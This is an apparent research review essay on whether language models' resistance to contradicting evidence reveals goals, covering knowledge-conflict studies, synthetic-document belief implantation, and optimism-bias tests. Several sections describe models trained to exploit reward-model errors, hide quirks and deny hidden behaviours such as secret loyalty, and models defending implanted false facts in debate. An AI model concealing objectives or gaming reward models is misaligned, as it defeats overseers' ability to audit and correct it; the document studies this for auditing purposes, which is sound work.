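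GPT-5.5 and Claude each abandoned about seven in ten of their answers even about the best-known subjects. (The preprint's discussion of safety gives 94.6 percent as GPT-5.5's figure for well-known facts, but its results table lists this figure for obscure ones.) *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for six other models in ten languages. When shown one contrary passage, the models kept only 13.4 percent of their correct answers to questions about people, works and other entities, and 28.4 percent to questions that needed more reasoning. The reasoning questions had yes-or-no answers, though, so a model that was guessing would have kept half of its answers.

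Jeripity Venkata also varied the instructions on 100 of the questions. When told to use only the document, the models adopted nearly every false answer. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 adopted 6 percent of the false answers, Claude 8, Gemini 12, Llama 51 and DeepSeek 71. Gemini had shown almost no resistance before, so it evidently could keep its answers but didn't by default. The subject's fame still made a difference under this instruction, most of all for DeepSeek, which adopted 76 percent of the false answers about obscure subjects and 39 percent of those about well-known ones.

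The preprint offers these results as part of a general account of why earlier experiments disagreed. It proposes that the quality of a passage matters most when the passage stands alone, that how well the model knows the fact matters most when memory and passage openly compete, and that the instruction overrides both. This would help explain why models resisted Longpre and colleagues' swapped names but accepted Xie and colleagues' fluent passages. But Jeripity Venkata didn't vary the quality of his own sentences, so the part of the account about quality rests on comparing studies that differ in many other ways.

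The whole study calls for caution because one independent researcher wrote it and at least two of its references attach the wrong names to papers, so its account of earlier research needs checking. DeepSeek gave neither the original nor the false answer in a quarter of the conversations, which means it kept its own answer only about a fifth of the time.

A bigger problem is that page views measure confidence only indirectly. Without a document, the models answered 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so many of their answers were probably guesses rather than memories. If they guessed more often about obscure subjects, the effect of fame may mostly reflect the difference between knowing and guessing. Llama's results fit this explanation. When the prompt included its earlier answer, Llama adopted the false sentence in 83 percent of cases where that answer had been wrong and 57 percent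 where it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

Some models may not be more confident about famous facts than obscure ones. Yu and colleagues found that the Pythia models kept their answers more often for countries that appeared frequently in their training text. Fouilhé and colleagues found this effect in 17 of their 31 models but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their measure of word frequency doesn't match what Qwen3 was trained on.

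### Facts that change

One might expect a model to give up a changeable fact more readily than a permanent one, because a contradictory report should be stronger evidence against a fact that can change. Prime ministers lose office, so a report of a new one is easy to believe. A report that a dead composer was born somewhere else is harder to believe, because a birthplace can't change.

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that models adopted a passage's answer most often for facts that don't change. They used the public database Wikidata to separate facts that editors had changed from facts that nobody had edited, and added disputed facts from controversial Wikipedia articles. Three models of about 7 billion parameters answered questions with and without a passage. Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer in 78 percent of cases for unchanging facts, 64 percent for disputed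 ones and 61 percent for changeable ones. The order was the same for Mistral and Qwen2.

Marjanović and colleagues think that training text containing several answers to the same question leaves competing versions in the weights, which makes the fact harder to update. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that such competition can be traced to particular parts of the network in four other models. But a model that doesn't adopt the passage's answer hasn't necessarily kept its own. Llama-2 adopted the passage's answer 17 points less often for changeable facts than for unchanging ones, but it repeated its original answer only 3 points more often (9 percent versus 6 percent). The rest of the gap includes answers that matched neither memory nor passage. The models also answered only 7 to 13 percent of the questions correctly from memory, so they had little correct knowledge of most of these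 facts to begin with.

The number of edits had a correlation of −0.27 with how far the passage shifted Llama-2's answers, while popularity had a correlation of only 0.10. Marjanović and colleagues also measured the model's uncertainty by sampling ten answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and calculating their spread. This uncertainty had almost no relation to the size of the shift, which counts against the idea that confidence explains resistance. But consistency may have been a poor measure of knowledge here, because a model that knows very few of the answers can still repeat the same wrong one ten times.

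Jeripity Venkata tested both predictors on his own questions and got a different result. Page views predicted resistance, whereas the number of edits predicted nothing. There are several possible reasons:

- His questions were mostly about things like who directed a film, which don't change. Edits to such entries reflect tidying up by volunteers, not changes in the facts.
- He counted every edit to a subject's entry. For a question about the father of the US senator Rand Paul, this includes edits to anything else in the entry. Marjanović and colleagues counted only edits to the fact in question.
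- His models were much more capable, and he tested them after they had given an answer. The older models saw the passage only with the question.

With this many differences, the two results don't really contradict each other. Repetition in the training text may matter more for stable facts, and inconsistency more for changeable ones. Jeripity Venkata suggests checking this by repeating his test on changeable facts, such as those in DYNAMICQA. Augenstein, who worked on DYNAMICQA, has also warned that artificial passages exaggerate how often models reject the text they are given.

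### Heads that recall and heads that copy

Researchers have looked inside networks to see how a stored answer and a planted one compete. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible token before converting the scores to probabilities. The log-odds between two tokens equal the difference between their logits. Each attention head slightly raises some logits and lowers others, so contributions from different parts of the network add up in the same units as evidence does under Bayes' rule.

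Yu and colleagues calculated how much each of the 384 heads in a Pythia model contributed to the logits for the memorised city and the city in the prompt. They found memory heads, which consistently favoured the memorised answer, and in-context heads, which favoured the answer in the prompt. They then multiplied the output of a single memory head by −0.7, which reversed its influence. With this change, the model gave the prompt's answer 88 percent of the time and the memorised answer 4 percent. Making the model give the memorised answer was harder. The head they reversed specifically promoted geographic information, so it may have little effect on questions about other subjects.

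In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced the process in GPT-2 XL by switching off parts of the network and seeing how the answer changed. In the early layers, the small neural networks that follow attention add information about the words in the prompt. Attention then carries the question to the last token, and in the later layers memory heads fetch the stored answer while context heads copy the planted one. In eight models, removing selected heads raised the average share of memorised answers from 50 to 94 percent, and removing other heads raised the share of planted answers from 50 to 89 percent.

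This competition could produce the pattern from the start of the section without any special protection for a claim. Suppose the memory heads' combined contribution favours Warsaw by 6.9 for a well-learned fact and by 2.2 for a poorly learned one, while the context heads favour London by 1.4 in both cases. Warsaw then has a probability of about 0.996 in the well-learned case and 0.69 in the poorly learned one. These match the Bayesian answers for a 4-to-1 passage, but only because the invented contribution of 1.4 is about ln 4. There is no obvious mechanism by which a head that copies a name from the prompt would adjust its contribution to how strong the passage is as evidence.

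Apparent resistance may not come from memory. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one sentence supporting the true capital and one supporting a false capital, it chose the true one 97.6 percent of the time. Yet it mostly copied that answer from the prompt and no longer retrieved it from its weights. Memory may have helped it choose between the sentences, but a researcher who saw only the answers couldn't tell whether the model had copied the name or recalled it.

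The division into two kinds of head is also too simple, because the same head can favour the memorised answer or the planted one depending on how the contradiction is presented. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off individual heads in Gemma-2b and identified the four whose removal most helped the planted answer when the contradiction was a single sentence. When the contradiction was a coherent paragraph, removing two of those heads hurt the planted answer and helped the memorised one.

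Combining interventions didn't work reliably either. When a coherent paragraph contradicted it, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most helpful component raised this to 0.12 and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues conclude that what a head does depends on the input it gets from earlier layers, and that many heads therefore carry memory and context at once.

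Fouilhé and colleagues repeat this warning in their 2026 replication, although they didn't test individual heads. They did check which answer ranked higher at each layer of their models. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network, which agrees with the earlier work on where the competition takes place.

### Looking for a goal in the competition

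Nothing in these experiments suggests that the model has a goal that Warsaw be the capital of Poland. The attention head that Yu and colleagues reversed affected answers about countries in general. If favouring a stored answer were enough to make something a goal, the model would have a separate goal for every capital it had memorised, including that Nairobi be the capital of Kenya and that Lima be the capital of Peru.

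A signal that registers the conflict itself is a more promising candidate, because a system with a goal has to detect the gap between that goal and its current state. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the internal numbers of Llama3-8B. The probes detected with about 90 percent accuracy whether a passage contradicted the model's stored answer, and were most accurate around the 14th layer. Other probes predicted which answer the model would give, and their accuracy rose until about the 16th layer. So the network seems to register a conflict slightly before it selects an answer.

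But revising a belief also requires noticing that the evidence disagrees with it, so a conflict signal can't show which of the two is happening. The models could only answer, so they took no other action that might distinguish the two. The probes also may not be detecting a conflict with memory. The main results used passages with swapped names, which often contradict themselves, and a probe could learn to detect those contradictions instead.

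The experiments don't rule out goals either. A goal stored as an optimistic prior might well reach the output through the same attention heads as a fact, and it would then look exactly like a well-learned memory.

The figures do show how little an unchanged answer is worth as evidence of a goal. An earlier calculation assumed that 30 percent of ordinary beliefs resist a contradicting passage, and it gave a resistant claim about a 3 percent chance of being a goal. That 30 percent was invented, but it is close to how GPT-5.5 and Claude behaved on well-known facts after committing to an answer, where they failed to adopt the false one 29 and 28 percent of the time. (The calculation's other assumptions remain guesses.)

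A claim would be more interesting if it showed much more residual resistance than other claims with the same parametric confidence, on the same kind of subject and against equally strong passages. Confidence alone couldn't explain the difference, but it could arise because the training text repeated that claim in many more forms or because fine-tuning rewarded the model for defending it. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to know how the model learned each claim, which they rarely do for facts learned in pre-training.

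## Implanted facts as a control

Researchers can get around this problem by putting the claim into the model themselves. A counterevidence test for goals needs to be tried on models that have gained a belief but no new goal, as well as on models that have gained a goal. Doctors likewise try a new blood test on people they know are healthy and people they know are ill, because a test that comes back positive for everyone is useless.

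The earlier calculation of how much resistance is worth used invented rates for both groups, and control models could replace them with measured ones.

Much of the work on the belief group already exists. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to find out whether safety researchers could control what a model believes. They measured belief depth, which is how far an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pre-training. A deep belief affects the model's answers on related subjects, survives scrutiny, and resembles genuine knowledge in the model's internal representations.

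### Three ways to implant a false fact

The facts came in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number | Example | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its cracks by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 | News reports in the training text |
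| After the training cutoff | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training text |

(The appendix lists at least one of the last five, the June 2025 attack on two Minnesota lawmakers, in what appears to be its true form.)

For each fact, the researchers had a several-paragraph description of a world where it was true, with invented experts and consequences. They then tried three ways of getting the model to accept the fact.

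The simplest method was prompting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.

The second was AlphaEdit, which changes a stored fact directly. It treats a layer of the network as a table that links subjects to facts, and calculates a change to the weights so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" is linked to 450°F instead of 350°F. It allows only changes that should leave the model's other knowledge unchanged. Because AlphaEdit needs short statements, the researchers had to break each description into single sentences.

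The third was synthetic document finetuning, which imitates pre-training:

1. A language model lists kinds of documents that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles, and then thinks of specific documents of each kind.
2. It writes 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, criticises them and revises them.
3. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and add 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model does not have to predict the tag. Without the tag and the web pages, it tends to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.
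4. The model trains on the whole collection by predicting the next token. The training adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones as they were.

The documents for one fact cost about $80. Models typically began to accept a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the egregious facts needed the most.

This procedure never rewards the model for defending the fact or making it true. It only trains the model to predict text in which people take the fact for granted, so the model is a good candidate for having a new belief without a new goal.

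The prompted and document-trained models both used most of the facts in new situations. After training on the cake documents, for example, a model would write smart-oven software and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs as if cakes bake at 450°F. AlphaEdit mostly failed this test, often implanting one detail of a story without the rest.

### Debate, warnings and longer reasoning

One robustness test challenged the implanted claim with a system prompt that told the model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the error in a passage that repeated the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

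The warning barely affected the document-trained models, but made the prompted ones much less likely to repeat the claim. Asked about the Kansas vote, for instance, the prompted model now correctly said that the abortion amendment had failed, while the document-trained model still said it had passed by 52 to 48 percent. Document-trained models also usually failed to find the error in the passage, except when the fact was egregious, and they kept most of their claims through the debate. Some tried to persuade the other model by citing details from the invented story.

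Slocum and colleagues also implanted six facts in a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and used four methods to lengthen its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. No method consistently weakened the implanted claims. The model switched answers partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases, sometimes from the true answer to the false one. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

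Two features of these tests may exaggerate the resistance. The scoring discards ambiguous answers, so a model that became unsure would not be counted, just as the memorization ratio leaves out third answers. The arguments in the debates could also be poor. In the published Kansas debate, Claude mostly objects that such a narrow win could not have changed the law so quickly, but a narrow win can change the law at once. Claude also never cites a report that the amendment failed. An ideal reasoner who believed the 52 to 48 result wouldn't give it up on these grounds.

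### Search results and egregious facts

Evidence from documents had much more effect. When the model acted as an agent in a simulation with web search, search results giving the true account substantially reduced its belief in the implanted facts. The same account was less persuasive when it came from a user, and least persuasive in a system prompt.

They then ran the test in reverse, giving the original model search results that contained the false account. For most kinds of fact, it adopted the falsehood about as readily as the document-trained models had returned to the truth, so implanted facts and ordinary memories were about equally easy to change in this test.

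Models abandoned the egregious implanted facts more easily. One model used the inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When shown the true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely, models did not reliably choose the egregious falsehoods, whether researchers had used prompting or document training to implant them.

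How firmly a claim took hold depended partly on the model's prior beliefs. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained around 60 percent of the variation between facts on most measures. This would be expected if parametric confidence in the old fact works against the new one.

The researchers also looked inside the models with probes trained on simple true and false statements. For most facts outside the egregious group, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. This held for prompted models as well as document-trained ones, although the prompted models often abandoned the claims in debate. So a model can internally represent a claim as true and still give it up easily when challenged.

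A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The true facts were included so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic text. New probes trained specifically to detect the false facts identified most of them, even on subjects left out of the probes' training. They missed all the false facts dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it. One of these probes relied partly on signs of surprise, probably because the synthetic documents often present their claims as unexpected.

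The debate results are the most worrying for anyone trying to detect goals. Training on documents alone led models to defend some claims for four turns against a capable opponent. A test that treats such a defence as the sign of a goal would mistake an implanted claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, for a goal. A test that used search results would have flagged fewer of these claims, so the result depends heavily on the counterevidence the experimenter chooses.

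### A belief, or a habit of defending it

One could reply that these models aren't a clean control because the documents might have taught them to defend the claim as well as to believe it. Calling a fact "surprising but true" is a response to doubt, and the models were trained on thousands of texts that do this.

Documents can instil behaviour. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) installed four hidden quirks in models by training them only on synthetic documents in the first stage. But one of those documents concerns a fictional model that the trained model is meant to identify with, whereas documents about cake don't describe how a language model should behave.

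A follow-up experiment shows more directly that resistance can rise without new evidence. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They wanted the model to accept any new fact placed in the tag. In their push-back test, a user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted its claim, but produced no source. The model gave up its claims more often than models trained on documents about one particular fact.

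Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering as if the tagged fact were true without ever mentioning the tag. Afterwards the model resisted push-back more often, although it had received no further evidence for the facts in the test. Part of the increase may come from more frequent assertions of the fact in its first answers, because a conversation counted as resistance only if the model also asserted the fact at the start. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training could have taught the model to stop naming its source without changing how strongly it believes the facts.

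Other results suggest that document training does more than teach a model to argue. A fixed habit of defending the claim would not explain why the models gave in to search results. Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which its instructions said that the fact was false and that it must pretend otherwise. The model stopped making the claim once they removed the instructions. Removing the text at the top can't fully explain this change, because conversations that merely carried a warning that their content was false still implanted all but the egregious facts.

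In another test, a false answer would have harmed someone. A model told to pretend the claims were true often stopped asserting the subtle falsehoods and the false news events, but document-trained models were much more likely to keep asserting them, as we would expect if they took the claims to be true.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs that a model trained on a false fact still represented it as false internally. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates numbers from the middle of the network into words the model is disposed to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model processed the false fact from its prompt. In the model trained on that fact, they were about as rare as for true statements. This is evidence against the idea that the trained model defends a claim it represents as false, but it doesn't rule out a model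 that both believes the claim and has learned to argue for it.

Even if the reply is right, the debate test still fails, because arguing that a claim is true is different from trying to make it true. A defence lawyer who argues that her client was at home on the night of the burglary is not trying to make that the case. Similarly, a model's habit of arguing for 450°F does not amount to a goal that cakes be baked at that temperature.

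If the documents used to implant a fact also teach the model a habit of arguing, the control would make ordinary beliefs seem more resistant than they are. Researchers could check for this by implanting true facts with the same kind of documents. If the model defends these facts more than true facts it learned in pre-training and holds with equal confidence, the documents have added something besides belief.

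### Models with a hidden objective

The other half of the control is a model with an implanted goal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. According to Slocum and colleagues, Marks's team combined synthetic documents with reinforcement learning to give a model certain quirks, trained it not to mention them, and gave it to teams of auditors.

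The documents described errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to exploit some of these errors, and the model also exploited others it had only read about. This suggests that it had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, since separate habits would not have extended to the new cases.

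This model would be an interesting subject for a counterevidence test because its relevant beliefs and its objective came from different kinds of training. Suppose it were given a convincing report that reward models no longer favour chocolate. If its objective is to score well with reward models, it should stop adding chocolate and look for something else they favour. An auditor who searched only for claims that withstand evidence would see it give up the claim about chocolate and could miss the objective.

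It is unclear whether anyone has run a counterevidence test on a model with a hidden objective. Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims and say that their work does not cover normative beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger used their push-back test only on facts.

Suitable models may already exist. *AuditBench* (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that Slocum and colleagues used, to each show one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours are habits, such as flattery, but others, such as opposing AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, are closer to goals.

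These models are awkward to use, partly because researchers also trained them not to confess their hidden behaviour. A model with practice in denying things under questioning might hold out in a debate for that reason alone. Training in the hidden behaviour also doesn't always work. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers checked 13 smaller AuditBench models before using them, and only 7 showed their supposed behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an untouched model.

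### Matching a fact with a goal

Comparing the cake model with the chocolate model would show little about whether resistance to updating reveals a goal, because the two differ in subject, training and probably confidence. A better experiment would use the same claim as a plain fact in one model and as a goal in another.

Suppose two copies of a model train on the same documents about a fictional data centre, which say its server room is at 20 degrees and 45 percent humidity. Reinforcement learning in a simulation then rewards the first copy for keeping the temperature at 20 and the second for keeping the humidity at 45. If the training works, the temperature is a goal for the first copy and only a fact for the second, and the reverse is true of the humidity. In separate conversations, each copy then reads a report that the room is at 30 degrees and a report that the humidity is 70 percent.

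Each claim serves as its own control. If both models start with a probability of 0.90 for 20 degrees, and the report lowers it to 0.86 in the first and 0.69 in the second, the first has about 1.0 more residual resistance. The strength of the report cancels out because both models receive the same report. Researchers would need many such pairs, since a single result might depend on the details of one training run.

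Several other differences between the models could still affect the result:

- **Confidence.** In a successful simulation the room is usually at 20 degrees, so the reward training may itself make the first model more confident. The researchers should measure confidence after all training is complete and adjust the number of documents until the models match.
- **Practice with readings.** A model can't control a temperature without paying attention to the thermometer, and this may teach it to believe reports of 30 degrees. The second model should therefore practise reporting the temperature accurately.
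- **Amount of training.** *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves traces inside a model that fewer documents or more unrelated text can reduce. If one model had more specialised training than the other, a probe might detect that difference instead of the goal.
- **Concealment.** Neither model should have any training in hiding what it has learned.

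The researchers would also have to confirm that each model acquired the belief or goal they meant to give it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether document training implanted a belief takes essentially the same methods as checking whether any other model has one, and that role-play complicates both. Indirect questions can help test for the belief, but testing for the goal requires observing what the model does when it can change the temperature.

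If the models resisted more when the claim was also a goal, this would suggest they store such goals somewhat like optimistic priors, and researchers could use the measured rates to judge resistant claims in other models. If there was no difference, the models might store their goals separately, like preference priors. Either result would apply most directly to goals from this kind of reward training, because a goal that a model picked up in pre-training might take a different form.

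## Whether models resist unwelcome evidence more

A football supporter might be sure that her team will win because she has studied the league, or because she badly wants it to. Either way, news that the goalkeeper is injured may hardly affect her confidence. But if her confidence comes from studying the league, she should respond about equally to good and bad news of the same importance, whereas if it comes from wanting a win, she will probably welcome the good news and play down the bad.

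A more refined counterevidence test would compare how far equally strong good and bad news shift a model's confidence in the same claim. If a goal biases the model toward the claim, bad news should shift its confidence less than good news does. A model that is merely confident should resist both equally, so the comparison might avoid mistaking confidence in a well-known fact for evidence of a goal.

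### Separate learning rates for good and bad news

This comparison should also use log-odds. If a model gives a welcome outcome a probability of 0.90, 4-to-1 evidence for the outcome should raise that to about 0.97, and 4-to-1 evidence against it should lower it to about 0.69. These shifts are equal in log-odds, but in percentage points they are a rise of 7 and a fall of 21, so someone using percentage points might wrongly conclude that the model overreacts to bad news.

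*Belief Bias Identification* (2024) describes a model of belief updating with one weight for successes and another for failures. Both weights equal 1 for an ideal reasoner. A good-news effect means the weight for successes is larger than the weight for failures. Someone who underreacts to all evidence can still show this effect if she underreacts more to bad news.

Psychologists often use a simpler rule for learning by trial and error, the Rescorla–Wagner model. After each outcome, the learner moves her estimate *V* part of the way towards the reward *r* that she received:

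*V*<sub>new</sub> = *V* + *α*<sup>+</sup> × (*r* − *V*) if the reward was better than expected

*V*<sub>new</sub> = *V* + *α*<sup>−</sup> × (*r* − *V*) if it was worse

The learning rates *α*<sup>+</sup> and *α*<sup>−</sup> are numbers between 0 and 1. A learner is optimistic if *α*<sup>+</sup> is larger and pessimistic if *α*<sup>−</sup> is larger.

Suppose a slot machine pays 50 cents half the time and nothing otherwise. A player who expects 25 cents per turn has a learning rate of 0.8 for wins and 0.2 for losses. A win raises her estimate to 25 + 0.8 × 25 = 45 cents, while a loss lowers it to 25 − 0.2 × 25 = 20 cents. Wins and losses balance when her estimate, *V*, satisfies 0.8 × (50 − *V*) = 0.2 × *V*, which gives *V* = 40. Her estimate will therefore settle, on average, 15 cents too high, and further play won't correct it.

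### A model in a casino

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, on this kind of game. The model made 96 visits to four imaginary casinos, each with two slot machines. Before every choice, the prompt included the earlier payouts and an instruction to win as much as possible. The researchers ran the game 50 times and estimated the learning rates that best explained the model's choices. The rate was 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse ones. People who played a similar game in an earlier study showed the same bias, but less strongly.

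In a second game, the prompt also revealed what the other machine would have paid. The bias reversed for that machine, and the model learned more from disappointing outcomes than from pleasant ones. The model gave more weight to whatever suggested that it had chosen well. A general bias toward good news should have made it overrate both machines. Two learning rates, one for outcomes that confirmed its choice and one for those that didn't, explained its behaviour better than four.

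In the third game, "someone else played" the machine on some turns. The model learned equally from good and bad outcomes on those turns, but when it chose for itself, its learning rate was 0.35 for good outcomes and 0.08 for bad ones. It was instructed to maximise its winnings throughout, and another player's losses were as informative about a machine as its own. So the asymmetry depended on who had chosen, even though the goal stayed the same.

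The bias may be sensible. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to earn as much as possible in such games, and these networks showed the same three patterns while outperforming both Claude and people. One plausible reason is that a player only needs to know which machine is better, not exactly how much each pays, and discounting a few losses keeps her from abandoning the better machine after a run of bad luck. The researchers leave open whether language models also update this way in tasks where doing so would hurt their performance.

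They also caution that they inferred the learning rates from choices, and that another process might produce the same pattern. A tendency to repeat the previous choice is one candidate, because a player who stays with a machine after a loss looks much like one who ignored the loss.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) measured the same optimism bias as part of a set of psychology experiments on 35 language models. Of the seven well-known models it discusses in detail, all except Google's text-bison had a very strong bias. But developers have since replaced all seven, and a bias in choosing slot machines may not carry over to factual claims.

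### Probabilities that don't add up

Newer research has mostly measured static bias, meaning that a single estimate is skewed. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ask a model how likely an abstract person is to face a good or bad situation, then how likely the model itself is to face it. A model counts as optimistic if it rates good situations as more likely for itself than for the other person, and bad ones as less likely.

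Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, use inverted pairs instead. In one conversation a model estimates the probability that, say, a student passes an exam, and in another the probability that she doesn't. The two answers should add up to 100 percent. Their score, called Skew, is:

Skew = *P*(good) − (100 − *P*(bad))

They averaged this over 60 scenarios for each of 16 models and classified 14 models as optimistic, with scores between +4.2 and +16.6. They classified the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), as pessimistic. When a scenario stated the probability outright, every model repeated it correctly.

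The score doesn't measure optimism, though. The formula simplifies to *P*(good) + *P*(bad) − 100, so a model scores +20 whether it gives success 70 percent and failure 50 percent or the reverse. An optimist who gives every success 80 percent and every failure 20 percent scores zero. The paper's opening example, a startup with a 70 percent chance of success and a 15 percent chance of failure, scores −15 and would count as pessimistic.

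A positive score does show that a model overstates the probability of whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave good outcomes an average probability of about 57 percent and bad ones 56 percent. Cho and Koshiyama describe this as inflating both rather than as optimism, but they still include the model among the 14. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave good outcomes about 43 percent and bad ones 49 percent, which looks more like pessimism. However, the scenarios have no known true probabilities, so the correct averages are unknown.

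Comparing models before and after post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant) is informative whatever one calls the score. After post-training, the score fell by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs of Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four pairs of Llama models. Both models in a pair had the same pre-training, so the difference comes from post-training. A tilt in a chat model's estimates may therefore reveal little about what it learned in pre-training.

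Even a sound measure of static bias would not measure an update asymmetry, because either can occur without the other. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.60 for a welcome outcome and a model starts at 0.80. If it then shifts its log-odds by ln 4 after 4-to-1 evidence in either direction, its estimates stay too high but its updates are even. Another model might start with an unbiased estimate of 0.50, raise its log-odds by 1.4 after good news, and lower them by only 0.7 after equally strong bad news. After one report of each kind, its estimate would have risen to 0.67.

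One part of *OptimismBench* comes closer to testing updates. Adding a positive sentence to a scenario raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 13 to 15 points, while adding a negative sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. But the two sentences weren't equally strong evidence. In the published example, the positive sentence says that a startup's founder has ten years of experience in the industry, and the negative one says that she has never founded a startup before, which is true of many founders. Claude's estimates moved further after the positive sentence even though its static score suggested pessimism, so that score did not predict which kind of news would move them more.

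### Patients who get worse

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026), the most careful test of updating, found a bias towards bad news. It used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. A model first estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers then kept that estimate and the patient's earlier readings fixed and supplied new readings that were better or worse by the same amount. A strong change moved the breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points and the supply of extra oxygen by 4 litres a minute.

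They ran this test only on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, with 4,545 pairs of consecutive readings. The first three columns of results are in percentage points:

| Size of the change | Rise in risk after worsening | Fall in risk after improvement | Difference | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 | 11.7 | 4.8 | −0.030 |
| Moderate | 30.9 | 18.7 | 12.1 | 0.061 |
| Strong | 45.2 | 25.6 | 19.7 | 0.158 |

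When the new passage only repeated the old readings, the model's estimate moved by less than one point on average, so the model wasn't just reacting to having more text.

The last column corrects for the limited room on the probability scale. A model that has estimated a risk of 20 percent can raise it by 80 points but lower it by only 20. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each rise by the room above the earlier estimate and each fall by the room below it, then subtracted the fall fraction from the rise fraction. After this correction, the model responded slightly more to improvement than to worsening when the change was subtle, but it still responded more to worsening when the change was moderate or strong.

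An ideal reasoner would not always score zero on this corrected measure. Starting from 20 percent, 4-to-1 evidence should raise the risk to 50 percent or lower it to about 6. The rise covers 30 of the 80 points available (0.375) and the fall about 14 of 20 (0.71), so the difference is about −0.33. Starting from 80 percent, it would be +0.33. This probably doesn't explain the main result, because the difference after strong changes was largest, at 0.324, among patients with the lowest earlier risk, where an ideal reasoner would tend to score below zero. Still, comparing shifts in log-odds would have avoided the problem.

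A bigger difficulty is that equal changes in a reading are not always equally strong evidence. If a patient's oxygen saturation falls from 96 to 89 percent, a doctor should worry. A rise of 7 points from 96 is impossible, and even a rise to 100 is weak evidence of improvement in a patient who was already breathing well. The researchers kept all readings within physiological limits, which probably made some improvements smaller than the matching deteriorations. An ideal doctor might therefore show some of the same asymmetry.

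This result probably arises because medical writing treats deterioration as more urgent than recovery, since missing it can kill someone. That explanation is much likelier than Qwen3-8B wanting patients to need ventilators, so greater resistance to one kind of news does not necessarily reveal a wish.

### Habit, biased belief or preference

At least three things could make a model favour one outcome over another in its estimates:

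- **A learned habit of judgement.** The model gives some kinds of evidence more weight because its training text or later training did, as with signs that a patient is getting worse.
- **An optimistically biased belief.** The model thinks a welcome outcome is more probable than the evidence supports. This doesn't require wanting the outcome, since a model trained mostly on stories about successful startups could overestimate their chances.
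- **A preference.** The model favours the outcome and gives evidence for it more weight as a result, like the hopeful football supporter.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models invented arguments for buying and selling shares in 427 large American companies. When each side had the same number of arguments, some models chose the same side almost every time. On a consistency score where 1 means always giving the same answer for a company, Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.96 for energy companies, while GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48 across industries.

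Lee and colleagues call this leaning a preference but also attribute it to the models' parametric knowledge, which would make it a belief. Balanced evidence should leave a reasoner's opinion unchanged. The models reversed their decisions nearly every time they saw only opposing arguments, but much less often when they also saw a few supporting ones. A firm belief could explain that result. It could also explain what happened when Xie and colleagues gave models one passage supporting their original answer and one opposing it.

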